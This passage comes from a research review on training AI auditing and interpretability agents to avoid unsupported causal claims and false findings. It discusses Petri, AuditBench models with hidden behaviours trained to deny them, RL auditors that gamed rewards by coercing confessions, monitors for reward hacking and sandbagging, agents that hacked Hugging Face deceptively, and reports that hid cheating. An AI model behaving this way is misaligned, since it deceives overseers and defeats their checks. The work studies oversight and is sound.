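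The hint tests show more directly that the trained 8B model had learned to make causal claims without learning when they were true. When asked why it had given its verdict, the model attributed it to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of cases where it had not. For exam cues, the figures were 59% and 58%. Before training, the model hardly ever mentioned either kind of cue.

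The 397B model did better, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. But it still wrongly identified about three in ten of the cues that had made no difference as causes. When asked why a target had reached its verdict, Opus attributed the verdict to the user's opinion every time. When asked whether removing the opinion would change the verdict, it wrongly answered yes in only 3% to 12% of cases. Open questions seem to elicit causal claims that the same model would reject if asked about them directly.

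These tests may understate what the models learned. The hint conversations are short and contain one obvious cue, while the training conversations are long and have many possible causes. An explanation can also be correct but irrelevant to the edit that a simulator has to judge. In cases with a single clear trigger, training made the models more likely to name it. But the same pipeline produced the training data and this test, so the researchers treat the result as preliminary.

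The training format may encourage false claims. The reports contain results such as "about 97%" correct with neutral names, which an investigator obtained by running the target. The trained model has to write similar text without running anything, so it practises reporting experiments it has not run. Developers could create the same problem in an interpretability agent by training it on polished reports without the experimental records. If the training examples include the records, the agent can at least learn how the conclusions depend on the results. Developers also need to test the reports with strong readers, because this training would have appeared to work if tested only with a weak simulator.

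### Checking explanations against outcomes

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on written reasoning but used measured outcomes to decide which reasoning to reward. They added a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and ran the model with and without it. A simulator read the model's reasoning with the cue and predicted its answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrote the reasoning up to ten times to try to correct the prediction. Training then favoured reasoning that led to correct predictions.

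After this training, one model wrote that eating a husband's last doughnut was inconsiderate, but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion. The method does not discourage a model from following a cue, only from hiding that it did so or from blaming a cue that had no effect. To measure both, Hase and Potts used

G-mean = √(share of influential cues detected × share of harmless cues cleared)

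A simulator that blames the cue every time scores 0. Training raised the G-mean by about 35 points.

The gain was only about 2 points when the labels came from rerunning the model on questions with more general edits, such as changing "most" to "least". This figure is not directly comparable to the earlier one, because it measures ordinary accuracy and comes from separately trained models. But the difference is large, and Hase and Potts found no transfer between the two settings. On two of the four main datasets with general edits, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning.

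Another of their experiments suggests a reason. When the cue appeared only in the version that the simulator had to predict, the model had no indication of which cue to discuss and could only guess. General edits pose the same difficulty because they can change almost anything. Training also did little for cues that argued against an answer, raising their G-mean from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favoured one.

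### Deciding when to run an experiment

Three of these four projects train models to predict the effects of interventions that someone else chose, mostly on the models themselves. Hase and Potts instead train a model to write reasoning from which a separate simulator can predict such effects. None of the four trains an investigator to decide when an experiment is needed. The models cannot run a test before they answer, and "I would have to test that" never counts as a correct answer. Since an investigator could run the edits, better predictions would mainly help it choose which to try first.

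A model that ranks claims well can still be a poor guide to which cues to test. After training, the 397B model ranked claims from new investigations about as well as Opus, but it predicted an effect for only 11% of the opinions that had changed its verdict. An agent that tested a cue only when this model predicted an effect would miss the other 89%. With the 8B model, an agent that reported predicted effects as findings would report a false effect for 53% of the exam cues that had none.

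CHIVE's records could be a starting point for training this decision, because they contain series of experiments with their results, including edits that changed little. In a training task, an agent could see the first few results and then either run another experiment or make a claim, which would be checked against edits it had not seen. The agent would have to learn when another experiment was worth running. For claims about a model's internals, the task would need interventions like Li and colleagues' patches, and the agent would also have to choose which activation to replace and what to replace it with.

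## Training auditing agents without rewarding false findings

An auditing agent starts without knowing whether its target model has a problem. Developers need a training reward that separates good audits from bad ones. The obvious measure, how much the agent finds, also rewards false findings.

### Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing what to investigate, such as whether a model will deceive its user to protect its goals. An auditor model then plans a scenario and plays everyone in it except the target model. It sets the target's system prompt, sends messages, invents tools and their results, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement), and people read the ones that look most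 worrying. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

A worrying score describes a model's behavior in one invented situation, and finding the cause takes further experiments. In some of Petri's scenarios, target models working for fictional companies found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders. Anthropic's researchers changed one part of the scenario at a time and measured the average score for whistleblowing. Removing the model's explicit permission to act on its own had the largest effect for most models. For GPT-5, it lowered the score from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Removing the leaders' complicity or making the wrongdoing harmless also lowered the scores, but by less. Some models still tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. An auditor reading only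 the original transcripts could easily have reported that the harm caused the whistleblowing, when much of the effect came from the instructions.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so a Petri run can't show what the auditor missed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a way to avoid this problem called an auditing game, in which one team builds a model with a known problem and the auditors try to find it.

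### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Before this second stage, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. The stronger method, which explicitly penalised confessions, reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, according to the researchers' post on the benchmark.

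The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must reduce its findings to ten predictions. The run succeeds if a language model judges that at least one of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on every target.

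| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools did little good without the helper, partly because the agent didn't use them enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it.

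Two of the tools led agents towards false findings. Targets steered towards honesty often claimed misalignment they did not have, and the agents spent their effort investigating these claims. Agents with Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many probes as agents without them. Half of the agents that read the summaries tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents without the summaries almost never raised.

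AuditBench measures how often an agent finds a planted behaviour, and it would make a poor training reward on its own. An agent can make ten predictions and succeeds if any of them is right, so it isn't penalised for the wrong ones. An agent that had learned the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten without querying the target and succeed in 71% (10/14) of runs, a higher rate than agents achieve with the best tool. The benchmark also has no targets without a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often an agent reports a problem in a sound model. Penalising predictions that miss the planted behaviour would not be simple, because some of them may still be true. Llama has oddities of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove.

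In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two benign models. Two benign models are too few to establish a low rate of false findings, because an auditor that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

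### False alarms in practice

After AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators had to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They delegated much of this work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported a number of nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

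The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent thought the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents in the attack had approved the change. METR therefore had to worry about missed misconduct as well as invented findings.

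Better prompts helped somewhat. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have covered so much material in the time available. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the agents' explanations of what had happened were often overconfident. The investigators tried to get the agents to present their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to check.

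None of this gives an error rate, because nobody had the right answers. Hall and Thompson measured error rates in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), using agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled for misbehaviour. In METR's original tests, reported in *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), the best AI monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (hiding an ability). Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not apply to real cases, because most of the examples came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task.

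When reward hacking is rare, a 5% false-alarm rate can make most of an auditor's flags false. Suppose 1% of 100,000 transcripts contain reward hacking and an auditor catches 98% of them. It correctly flags 980 transcripts, but it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 that contain no reward hacking. About five flags in six are false. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which would make three flags in five false.

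Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are not good enough where people need to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. A standard correction shows why. If the auditor flags a share f of all transcripts, the true share of bad ones is

p = (f − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, f is 5.93%, so p = (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 1%, which is correct. But the correction needs accurate error rates. If the real false-alarm rate on the new transcripts were 4% and someone assumed it was still 5%, the estimate would be off by about one percentage point, which is as large as the quantity being measured.

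### Two rewards that failed

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5 to audit other models. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, so an auditor will learn to produce false findings if the reward doesn't distinguish them from true ones.

The researchers first rewarded auditors using a Petri-derived score for how concerning an audit's results were. The targets were production models with nothing planted in them. The researchers then planted a hidden behaviour in each target's system prompt and gave the auditor an all-or-nothing reward. The auditors learned to exploit both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. The auditor trained on the concerningness score ended up pressuring targets into confessions or failing outright, while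 the one trained on the all-or-nothing reward became aggressive and manipulative.

An auditor could raise a concerningness score without discovering anything. The auditor writes the scenario and plays the user, so it can make the situation more extreme or keep pushing until the target says something alarming. The transcript may show real bad behavior, but it is weak evidence of how the target behaves otherwise. A forced confession is even weaker evidence, since the steered targets in AuditBench confessed to problems they didn't have.

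An all-or-nothing reward looks safer because there is a right answer to check. But suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability q that its suspicion is correct. If a correct claim earns 1 and both a wrong claim and silence earn 0, making the claim earns q on average. The auditor should therefore report the suspicion even when q is 0.05. If a wrong claim costs c, the average reward becomes

q − (1 − q) × c

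and making the claim pays only when q is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 1, the auditor should be more than 50% sure, and with c = 4, more than 80% sure. This is a simplified model of the incentive, not Rosu and Wang's formula. It also leaves out something an auditor can learn when every target has a planted behaviour, which is that there is always something to find.

### Comparing two audits and adding benign targets

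Rosu and Wang then switched to a pairwise reward, in which a judge reads two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and decides which is better. This reward was harder to exploit, probably in part because comparing two audits lets the judge see whether an alarming result reflects the target or the way one auditor treated it.

The pairwise reward alone wasn't enough to prevent false findings. When two auditors investigate a target with a planted behaviour, the one that says nothing is wrong will usually deserve to lose, so the training still favours reporting a problem. Rosu and Wang found they had to mix in benign targets, which have no planted behaviour, to keep false positives low. In their best configuration, these made up half of each batch.

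After three passes through the training data, the Haiku auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus's 13.1, although the researchers had not trained for realism separately. On a composite of the scores, it matched Opus. Its skills also transferred to AuditBench, where the behaviours are in the targets' weights and the auditor works through Claude Code instead of the original tools.

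The realism scores remain low for both models. Realism matters because a target that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users. In a related study of coding audits, Anthropic measured realism as the share of comparisons in which a judge found the audit more realistic than a real Claude Code session, so 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the score from 4.6% to 32.8%. If the two scales are comparable, that is a larger gain than Rosu and Wang got from training.

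The false-positive score is impressive, but it comes from a test with a known mix of targets. Suppose it means that 0.4% of audits of benign targets produce a false finding. If a developer runs 1,000 audits and only five of the targets have a real problem, the auditor will produce about four false findings and at most five true ones. A person would still have to check every finding, but nine are far easier to check than the thousands of flags in the earlier example.

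### A shift towards controlled experiments

The change most relevant to causal claims was in the auditor's investigation strategy. Rosu and Wang had a small model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then grouped similar summaries and named the groups. As training went on, the best auditor settled on a strategy they call "controlled systematic experiments". It stopped pushing the target for a confession and instead varied the framing and the scenario, treating the target's answers as data. Auditors trained on several families of target models used a wider range of strategies.

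In one such experiment from AuditBench, an agent had the target write user messages, and the target invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated users from different AI labs and found that only the Anthropic researchers got unbroken praise. Agents with the tool for generating user messages identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another, while agents without it rarely did. If the prompts differed only in the user's employer, the comparison supports a causal claim about the employer's effect.

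The evidence that Rosu and Wang's auditor learned to run controlled experiments consists of summaries written by a language model. A summariser could describe an audit as a controlled experiment because the auditor tried several scenarios, even if the auditor changed five things from one scenario to the next. A stricter check would sample the audits and count how often the auditor compared two prompts that differed in only one respect, and how often its conclusion depended on such a comparison.

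### "Nothing is wrong" and "this is only a correlation"

Training on benign targets teaches an auditor when to report nothing, but it doesn't teach the auditor to report an association and say that it hasn't tested the cause. An auditor could correctly report nothing on every benign target and still get the cause wrong in every finding about a faulty one.

Suppose an auditor sends a target three draft papers from users who say they work at Anthropic, and the target praises all three. The auditor also sends three coding questions from users who don't name an employer, and gets ordinary answers. It then reports that the target flatters Anthropic researchers. If that is the planted behaviour, the report earns the full reward. But the six conversations would look the same if the target praised every draft paper, whoever wrote it. On a benign target the auditor would see no unusual praise, so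 it would never have to choose between these two explanations.

Developers could train auditors to avoid false findings by building targets in pairs, one that flatters Anthropic researchers and one that flatters anyone who shares a paper. In the initial scenarios, the two cues appear together: the user is an Anthropic researcher who shares a paper. An auditor that guesses which target it has will be right about half the time, but it can tell them apart by resubmitting the same paper under a different employer's name. If it runs out of attempts before doing so, the correct report is that praise accompanied both cues and that it has not separated them. The training would have to reward that report more than a lucky guess, which an all-or-nothing reward for naming the planted behaviour cannot do.

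Even this would test only causes that someone had thought to plant. A problem that emerges gradually in ordinary training may lack the short, exact description and known origin of a behaviour that Rosu and Wang put in a system prompt. Results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. In AuditBench, averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study that planted behaviours in 54 small models using seven training methods. The study's results cast doubt on whether such models are valid stand-ins for testing interpretability tools. The tools can do well on narrowly trained models because the training leaves unusual concepts in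 the activations.

The successful transfer to AuditBench shows that training on behaviours in system prompts can help an auditor find behaviours in weights. But the benchmark has no benign targets, so it can't show whether the low false-positive rate transfers too. Researchers could test this by running the trained auditor on the original Llama model and on copies that had the same amount of extra training on harmless data.

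### When the judge believes the report

A pairwise judge can also prefer a persuasive audit to one that tested its claim. If the planted behaviour is favouritism towards Anthropic, one auditor might swap the employer and report a modest difference, while another skips the test and gives a confident, detailed account of the target's loyalty to Anthropic. Both have identified the behaviour, but the judge may choose the second audit because it reads better. Training on that preference would teach auditors to write convincing accounts of causes they had not tested.

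An agent's own account of its actions can sway a reviewer. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026), a commentary on an Anthropic incident report, describes an AI reviewer that searched more than 140,000 transcripts for misbehaviour. Claude's written reasoning said that its surroundings were simulated, and the reviewer believed it. The reviewer flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it saw the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results. It was judging an agent's conduct rather than comparing two audits, but a judge that reads an auditor's account of its own work can be swayed in the same way.

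The judge has to assess the wording of an auditor's report, so the report cannot be hidden from it altogether. The judge could first read the record of prompts and responses, write down which causal claims they support, and only then see the two reports. Before training on the judge's choices, developers could also test whether false claims sway the judge. They would take pairs of identical transcripts, add to one report in each pair a control experiment that the auditor never ran, and count how often the judge prefers that report.

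## Rewarding claims that match their evidence

A judge that gives a persuasive report a single verdict can overlook an untested claim in it. Grading each claim separately makes this less likely. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recalls two questions from a graduate-school journal club: what did the experiment measure, and what claims does that support? In one example, a paper infers from lower protein levels in treated cells that a treatment suppresses the protein's production, but the cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. Developers need a way to measure this kind of mistake before they can train an interpretability agent to avoid it.

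### Grading one claim at a time

Suppose the agent in the earlier 200-prompt example had summed up its results in four claims. A grader could set them out like this:

| Claim | Level | Experiment in the log | Effect and control | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature tracks refusal | Association | Activations on 200 prompts | Correlation of 0.8 | Supported on these prompts |
| The model needs the feature to refuse | Intervention | Zeroing on 100 refused prompts | 2 refusals lost, against 3 for a random feature | Not supported |
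| Adding its direction makes the model refuse | Intervention | Steering on 100 answered prompts | 60 refusals, against 5 for a random direction | Supported at the strength tested |
| The feature controls refusal in chatbots | Intervention or higher | None on any other model | None | Too broad |

MechEvalAgent's checklist lacks this step of matching each causal sentence to a logged intervention. The level of a claim is easy to score if association counts as 1, intervention as 2 and a claim about the mechanism itself as 3:

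gap = max(0, level of the wording − level of the experiment)

Scope needs a separate check because a claim with a gap of 0 can still extend a result from one model to all models.

Software can do part of this work. Shen and colleagues convert each claim in an agent's paper into a "claim contract" that records its type, the components and data involved, the metric, the settings, the reported result and its place in the text. Their system then looks for the matching code and runs it.

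The grader also has to find the right run, since most unsupported numbers in agents' papers come from a different experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether the words around a number point to one result in the files, and compares the match with nearby decoy values. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and the annotators could trace most of the others too (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A reward that treated every uncertified claim as false would punish more sound claims than unsound ones. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. For training, it seems safer to add a third grade, "unresolved", for claims that are neither rewarded nor penalised until a person or a slower check settles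 them.

Even when a claim is correctly matched to its evidence, the test may not establish the claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim, the test run on it, and the tool's verdict. The tool guarantees only that the verdict follows from the test. If a log shows that ablating one feature removed 40 refusals, it confirms that number, but not that the feature is "the model's recognition of harm".

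### Words that imply a cause

A grader that searches only for the word "causes" will miss most causal claims. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared wording with method in 186 claims. It lists marker words for each level of claim. "Correlates with", "predicts" and "fires when" mark an association. "Influences", "mediates" and "is sufficient for" mark an intervention. "Encodes", "computes", "controls" and "is responsible for" mark the highest level, because they imply that the component does a particular job. "Drives" is not on the list, but most readers would take it as causal.

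| Wording | What a reader may expect | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The feature drives refusal" | Removing it reduces refusals | Ablation, compared with a random feature |
| "The layer encodes harmfulness" | The model uses this information | An edit to the information that changes behaviour |
| "The direction controls refusal" | Refusals rise and fall with it | Steering both ways at several strengths, compared with random directions |

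When seven language models applied the codebook, all seven agreed on the level of the method (what kind of experiment was run) for 69.9% of claims, but on the level of the wording (how much the sentence claims) for only 34.4%. An agent could reduce the ambiguity by tagging each claim with its level, but the grader would still have to check that the prose doesn't claim more than the tag, since people read the prose.

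*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem on a larger scale, using 1,170 articles from 18 leading journals, none of them randomised trials. For each article, two reviewers independently found the sentence linking an exposure to an outcome and rated how strongly it implied a cause, and a third made the final assessment. In the abstracts, 18.7% of these sentences strongly implied a cause, another 33.2% did so moderately and 34.2% did so weakly. Only 13.8% did not imply a cause at all. The most common linking word was "associate", and over half of the reviewers thought that even "association" implied some causation.

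The reviewers also rated each article's recommendations. In 44.5% of the articles, the recommendations implied a stronger causal claim than the linking sentence did. Causal language can also change between documents. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* reports that 27.2% of the statements examined in diabetes guidelines did not match the causal strength of the studies they cited. An interpretability report could make a similar jump by describing a feature as "associated with" a behavior throughout and then advising developers to remove the feature. That advice only makes sense if the feature has an effect, so the grader has to check it as a causal claim.

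Language models also tend to widen the scope of claims when they summarize research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping a quantity, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In an interpretability report, "zeroing the feature removed 45 of 100 refusals" might become "the feature produces refusals", and then "developers should remove this feature". For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

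Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common overall. Among summaries of medical abstracts, the share with a broad conclusion rose from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek and from 65% to 80% for ChatGPT-4o, though it fell from 31% to 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share in the original abstracts was 20%. These models are now several generations old, but the result is a reason to measure an instruction's effect before relying on it.

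### When an experiment is worth its cost

An agent that knows how a grader will score its claims can work out whether a test is worth running. Suppose the agent has found that a feature accompanies refusal, and assigns probability p to the feature also causing it. Under an illustrative scoring rule, a true causal claim scores 1, a false one scores −L, and a correct associational claim scores a. A perfect experiment reveals whether the feature causes refusal, but running it lowers the agent's score by k.

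As in the auditor example, an untested causal claim earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. Reporting the association earns a, so claiming the cause is better only if

p > (a + L) / (1 + L)

With a = 0.3 and L = 2, the threshold is 2.3/3, or about 0.77, so an agent that is 60% sure should not claim a cause on the correlation alone.

If it runs the experiment, it can claim the cause when there is one and report the association when there isn't. It can then expect to earn p + (1 − p) × a − k. Below the threshold, this is better than reporting the association straight away if

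p × (1 − a) > k

For the agent that is 60% sure, the experiment is worth up to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Raising the payment for caution makes the agent more reluctant to claim a cause, but it also makes the experiment less valuable:

| Payment for an associational claim (a) | Threshold for claiming a cause | Most an experiment is worth at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
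| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

With a = 0.9, the agent will write "is associated with" and stop unless the experiment takes almost no resources. Setting the reward for caution too high therefore discourages testing. An agent above the threshold may still benefit from testing, because the experiment protects it from the penalty. The experiment is then worth up to (1 − p) × (a + L), or 0.23 for an agent that is 90% sure when a is 0.3.

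If a judge gives a reward of 1 to any plausible causal story, the agent has no reason to test its story. It can earn 1 by writing the story alone, but at most 1 − k if it runs the experiment first, where k is the deduction for running it. A score that ignores intervention results has much the same effect, which may be why Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent rarely used its steering tool.

These rewards undervalue findings of no effect, such as "we removed the feature and refusals did not change", which are useful to a developer. An agent that tests the feature and finds no effect earns a − k, less than it would have earned without testing. If it is only 10% sure that the feature is the cause and a is 0.3, an experiment is worth just 0.07. If a correct finding of no effect also earned 1, an experiment would be worth up to 1 − a = 0.7 for any p below the threshold. That reward would have to be limited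 to assigned questions, because otherwise the agent could earn easy rewards by testing features that nobody suspected.

Real experiments also give wrong results. Suppose the experiment detects 80% of real effects and reports an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. With p = 0.6, a = 0.3 and L = 2, the experiment's value falls from 0.42 to 0.29. An agent trained on such payoffs would have a reason to prefer larger samples and better controls, as long as the grader checked the agent's claims against a more accurate experiment than the agent's own.

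### Rewards for calibrated confidence

An agent can act on such a threshold only if its estimate of p is roughly right. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the claims it is 60% sure of are true. Rewarding only right answers doesn't encourage calibration, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and trained it with

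reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for poor forecasts. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns only 0.2. In general, an honest statement of confidence earns p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

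Some other scoring rules can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than a real attempt. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty is bounded.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining two paragraphs from a longer set. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

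| Model | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated calibration error on the training task, with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty helped far less, lowering the error from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar tasks, the error still averaged 0.21, which is large, and Damani and colleagues found that the model could be highly confident in two contradictory answers. A developer should therefore expect worse calibration on a new target model than on those used in training.

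An interpretability agent could be asked whether ablating a feature will change the refusal rate by at least 30 percentage points, and its answer could be checked against an ablation it doesn't see. This reward would also favour testing. An agent that is 60% sure earns 0.36 on average without a test and 1 with a perfect test, so testing can raise its average reward by up to 0.64.

Calibration measures how well beliefs match outcomes, but it doesn't show where the beliefs came from. If 80% of features with a certain activation pattern affect refusal, an agent can be 80% confident that another such feature does too, and be perfectly calibrated, without ever having intervened on it. A developer who wants to remove that feature needs to know that nobody has tried removing it yet. The agent's report should therefore state both how confident the agent is and what kind of evidence it has.

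Several papers from 2026 extend the method. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* separates the training signals for accuracy and confidence. Each answer's confidence target combines whether that answer was right with how often the model was right over a group of attempts. *RL-ARC* keeps the Brier score but also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning. *Think Through Uncertainty* is the closest fit for reports, because the model gives a confidence for each claim in a long answer. These papers train on whether answers are correct, and none has the model run an experiment.

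### Rewards for admitting shortcuts

An agent may know that it skipped a control but not report it. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a "confession" after the main answer. They rewarded the confession's honesty independently of the answer's score, so a model didn't lose its reward for the task by admitting a shortcut. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), a later paper with a related method, the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour.

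*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights, which are switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reporter therefore cannot change the model's ordinary behaviour. This protects the model's other abilities, but any overclaiming in an interpretability agent's main report would also remain. A developer would have to publish the reporter's confession with the report or use it to correct the wording.

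The request for a confession needs to be specific. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which an agent had sent a broad query and never received the results. The user then asked a question that only those results could answer. Rocchia asked the model to add a structured record to its prose, with a section for anything unresolved. The model mentioned the missing results in only 29% of the records and wrote in the other 71% that nothing was unresolved. In a second run, it never mentioned the gap in the record when it had left it out of the prose. Yet in a preliminary check, the model had recognised the missing data in all 110 logs when asked directly whether any tool call had failed to return. Asking "which causal claims rest on an intervention you ran?" may therefore work better than leaving space for "limitations".

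Rocchia did not train the model to fill in the record, so the result doesn't measure how well trained confessions would work. Adding "Be honest in your response" reduced the share of answers that omitted the problem from 73% to 9%. Most of the improved answers mentioned the problem as a caveat but still used the old results. An interpretability agent could likewise admit that it ran no ablation and still call the feature "the cause" in its conclusion.

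Voluntary disclosure may also be rarer when an agent has cheated, which is when it matters more. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions on tasks where the instructions conflicted with the tests. After correcting for errors in the keyword search, the paper estimates that about 83% of final reports mentioned the conflict when the agent had not cheated, compared with about 51% when it had.

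Rewarding every admission would create the opposite problem of false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a control model, with no planted behaviour, that produced a detailed and alarming "confession" to goals nobody had given it. The question largely determined the details. Developers would need to check confessions against the logs and include runs in which the agent has nothing to admit. An agent that sincerely believes a correlation proves a cause would still have no shortcut to confess, so this reward can only supplement the grading of claims.

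### Tests that would expose overclaiming

Developers could test agents on the earlier pair of invented networks, in which a feature has the same correlation with refusal but opposite ablation results. An agent that only observes the networks and says "causes" both times is right about only one. If a pair counts as solved only when both reports are right, that agent scores 0%, and an agent that guesses separately for each network scores 25% on average. Developers could build such pairs from real models by measuring the effects of many features and matching those with equal correlations but different effects.

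Removing the ablation tool tests whether the agent's wording depends on its evidence. The agent can use the tool to establish which of the two networks it has. Without it, the agent should report for either network that the feature accompanies refusal and that its effect is unknown. An agent that makes causal claims equally often with and without the tool is not basing them on ablations.

Corrupted data can show whether the agent reads the results of its tests. The grader could reverse the sign of an intervention's effect, as suggested earlier for the name mover heads, or return results for another feature with a mismatched identifier. In the second case, the agent should notice that it has no valid result.

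Finally, some cases should have no effect to find, including random directions and features that correlate with refusal without influencing it. The agent should not know how many of these cases there are. Rocchia used a similar control, giving each faulty log a "clean twin" in which the query did return, and the graders found no false complaints about missing data in 400 answers. A developer needs many no-effect cases to show that false claims are rare. If the agent makes no errors in 20 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

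### A rule that blocks causal wording

Training may be unnecessary if a simple program can stop an agent from making unsupported causal claims. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a similar check for numbers. The system lists every value its experiments produced, and the writing agent can read this list but not change it. After the agent drafts a paper, a program checks that each number in the draft appears in the list under the right experimental condition. The program rejects the paper if it finds an unmatched number in the abstract, results or experiments section, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder.

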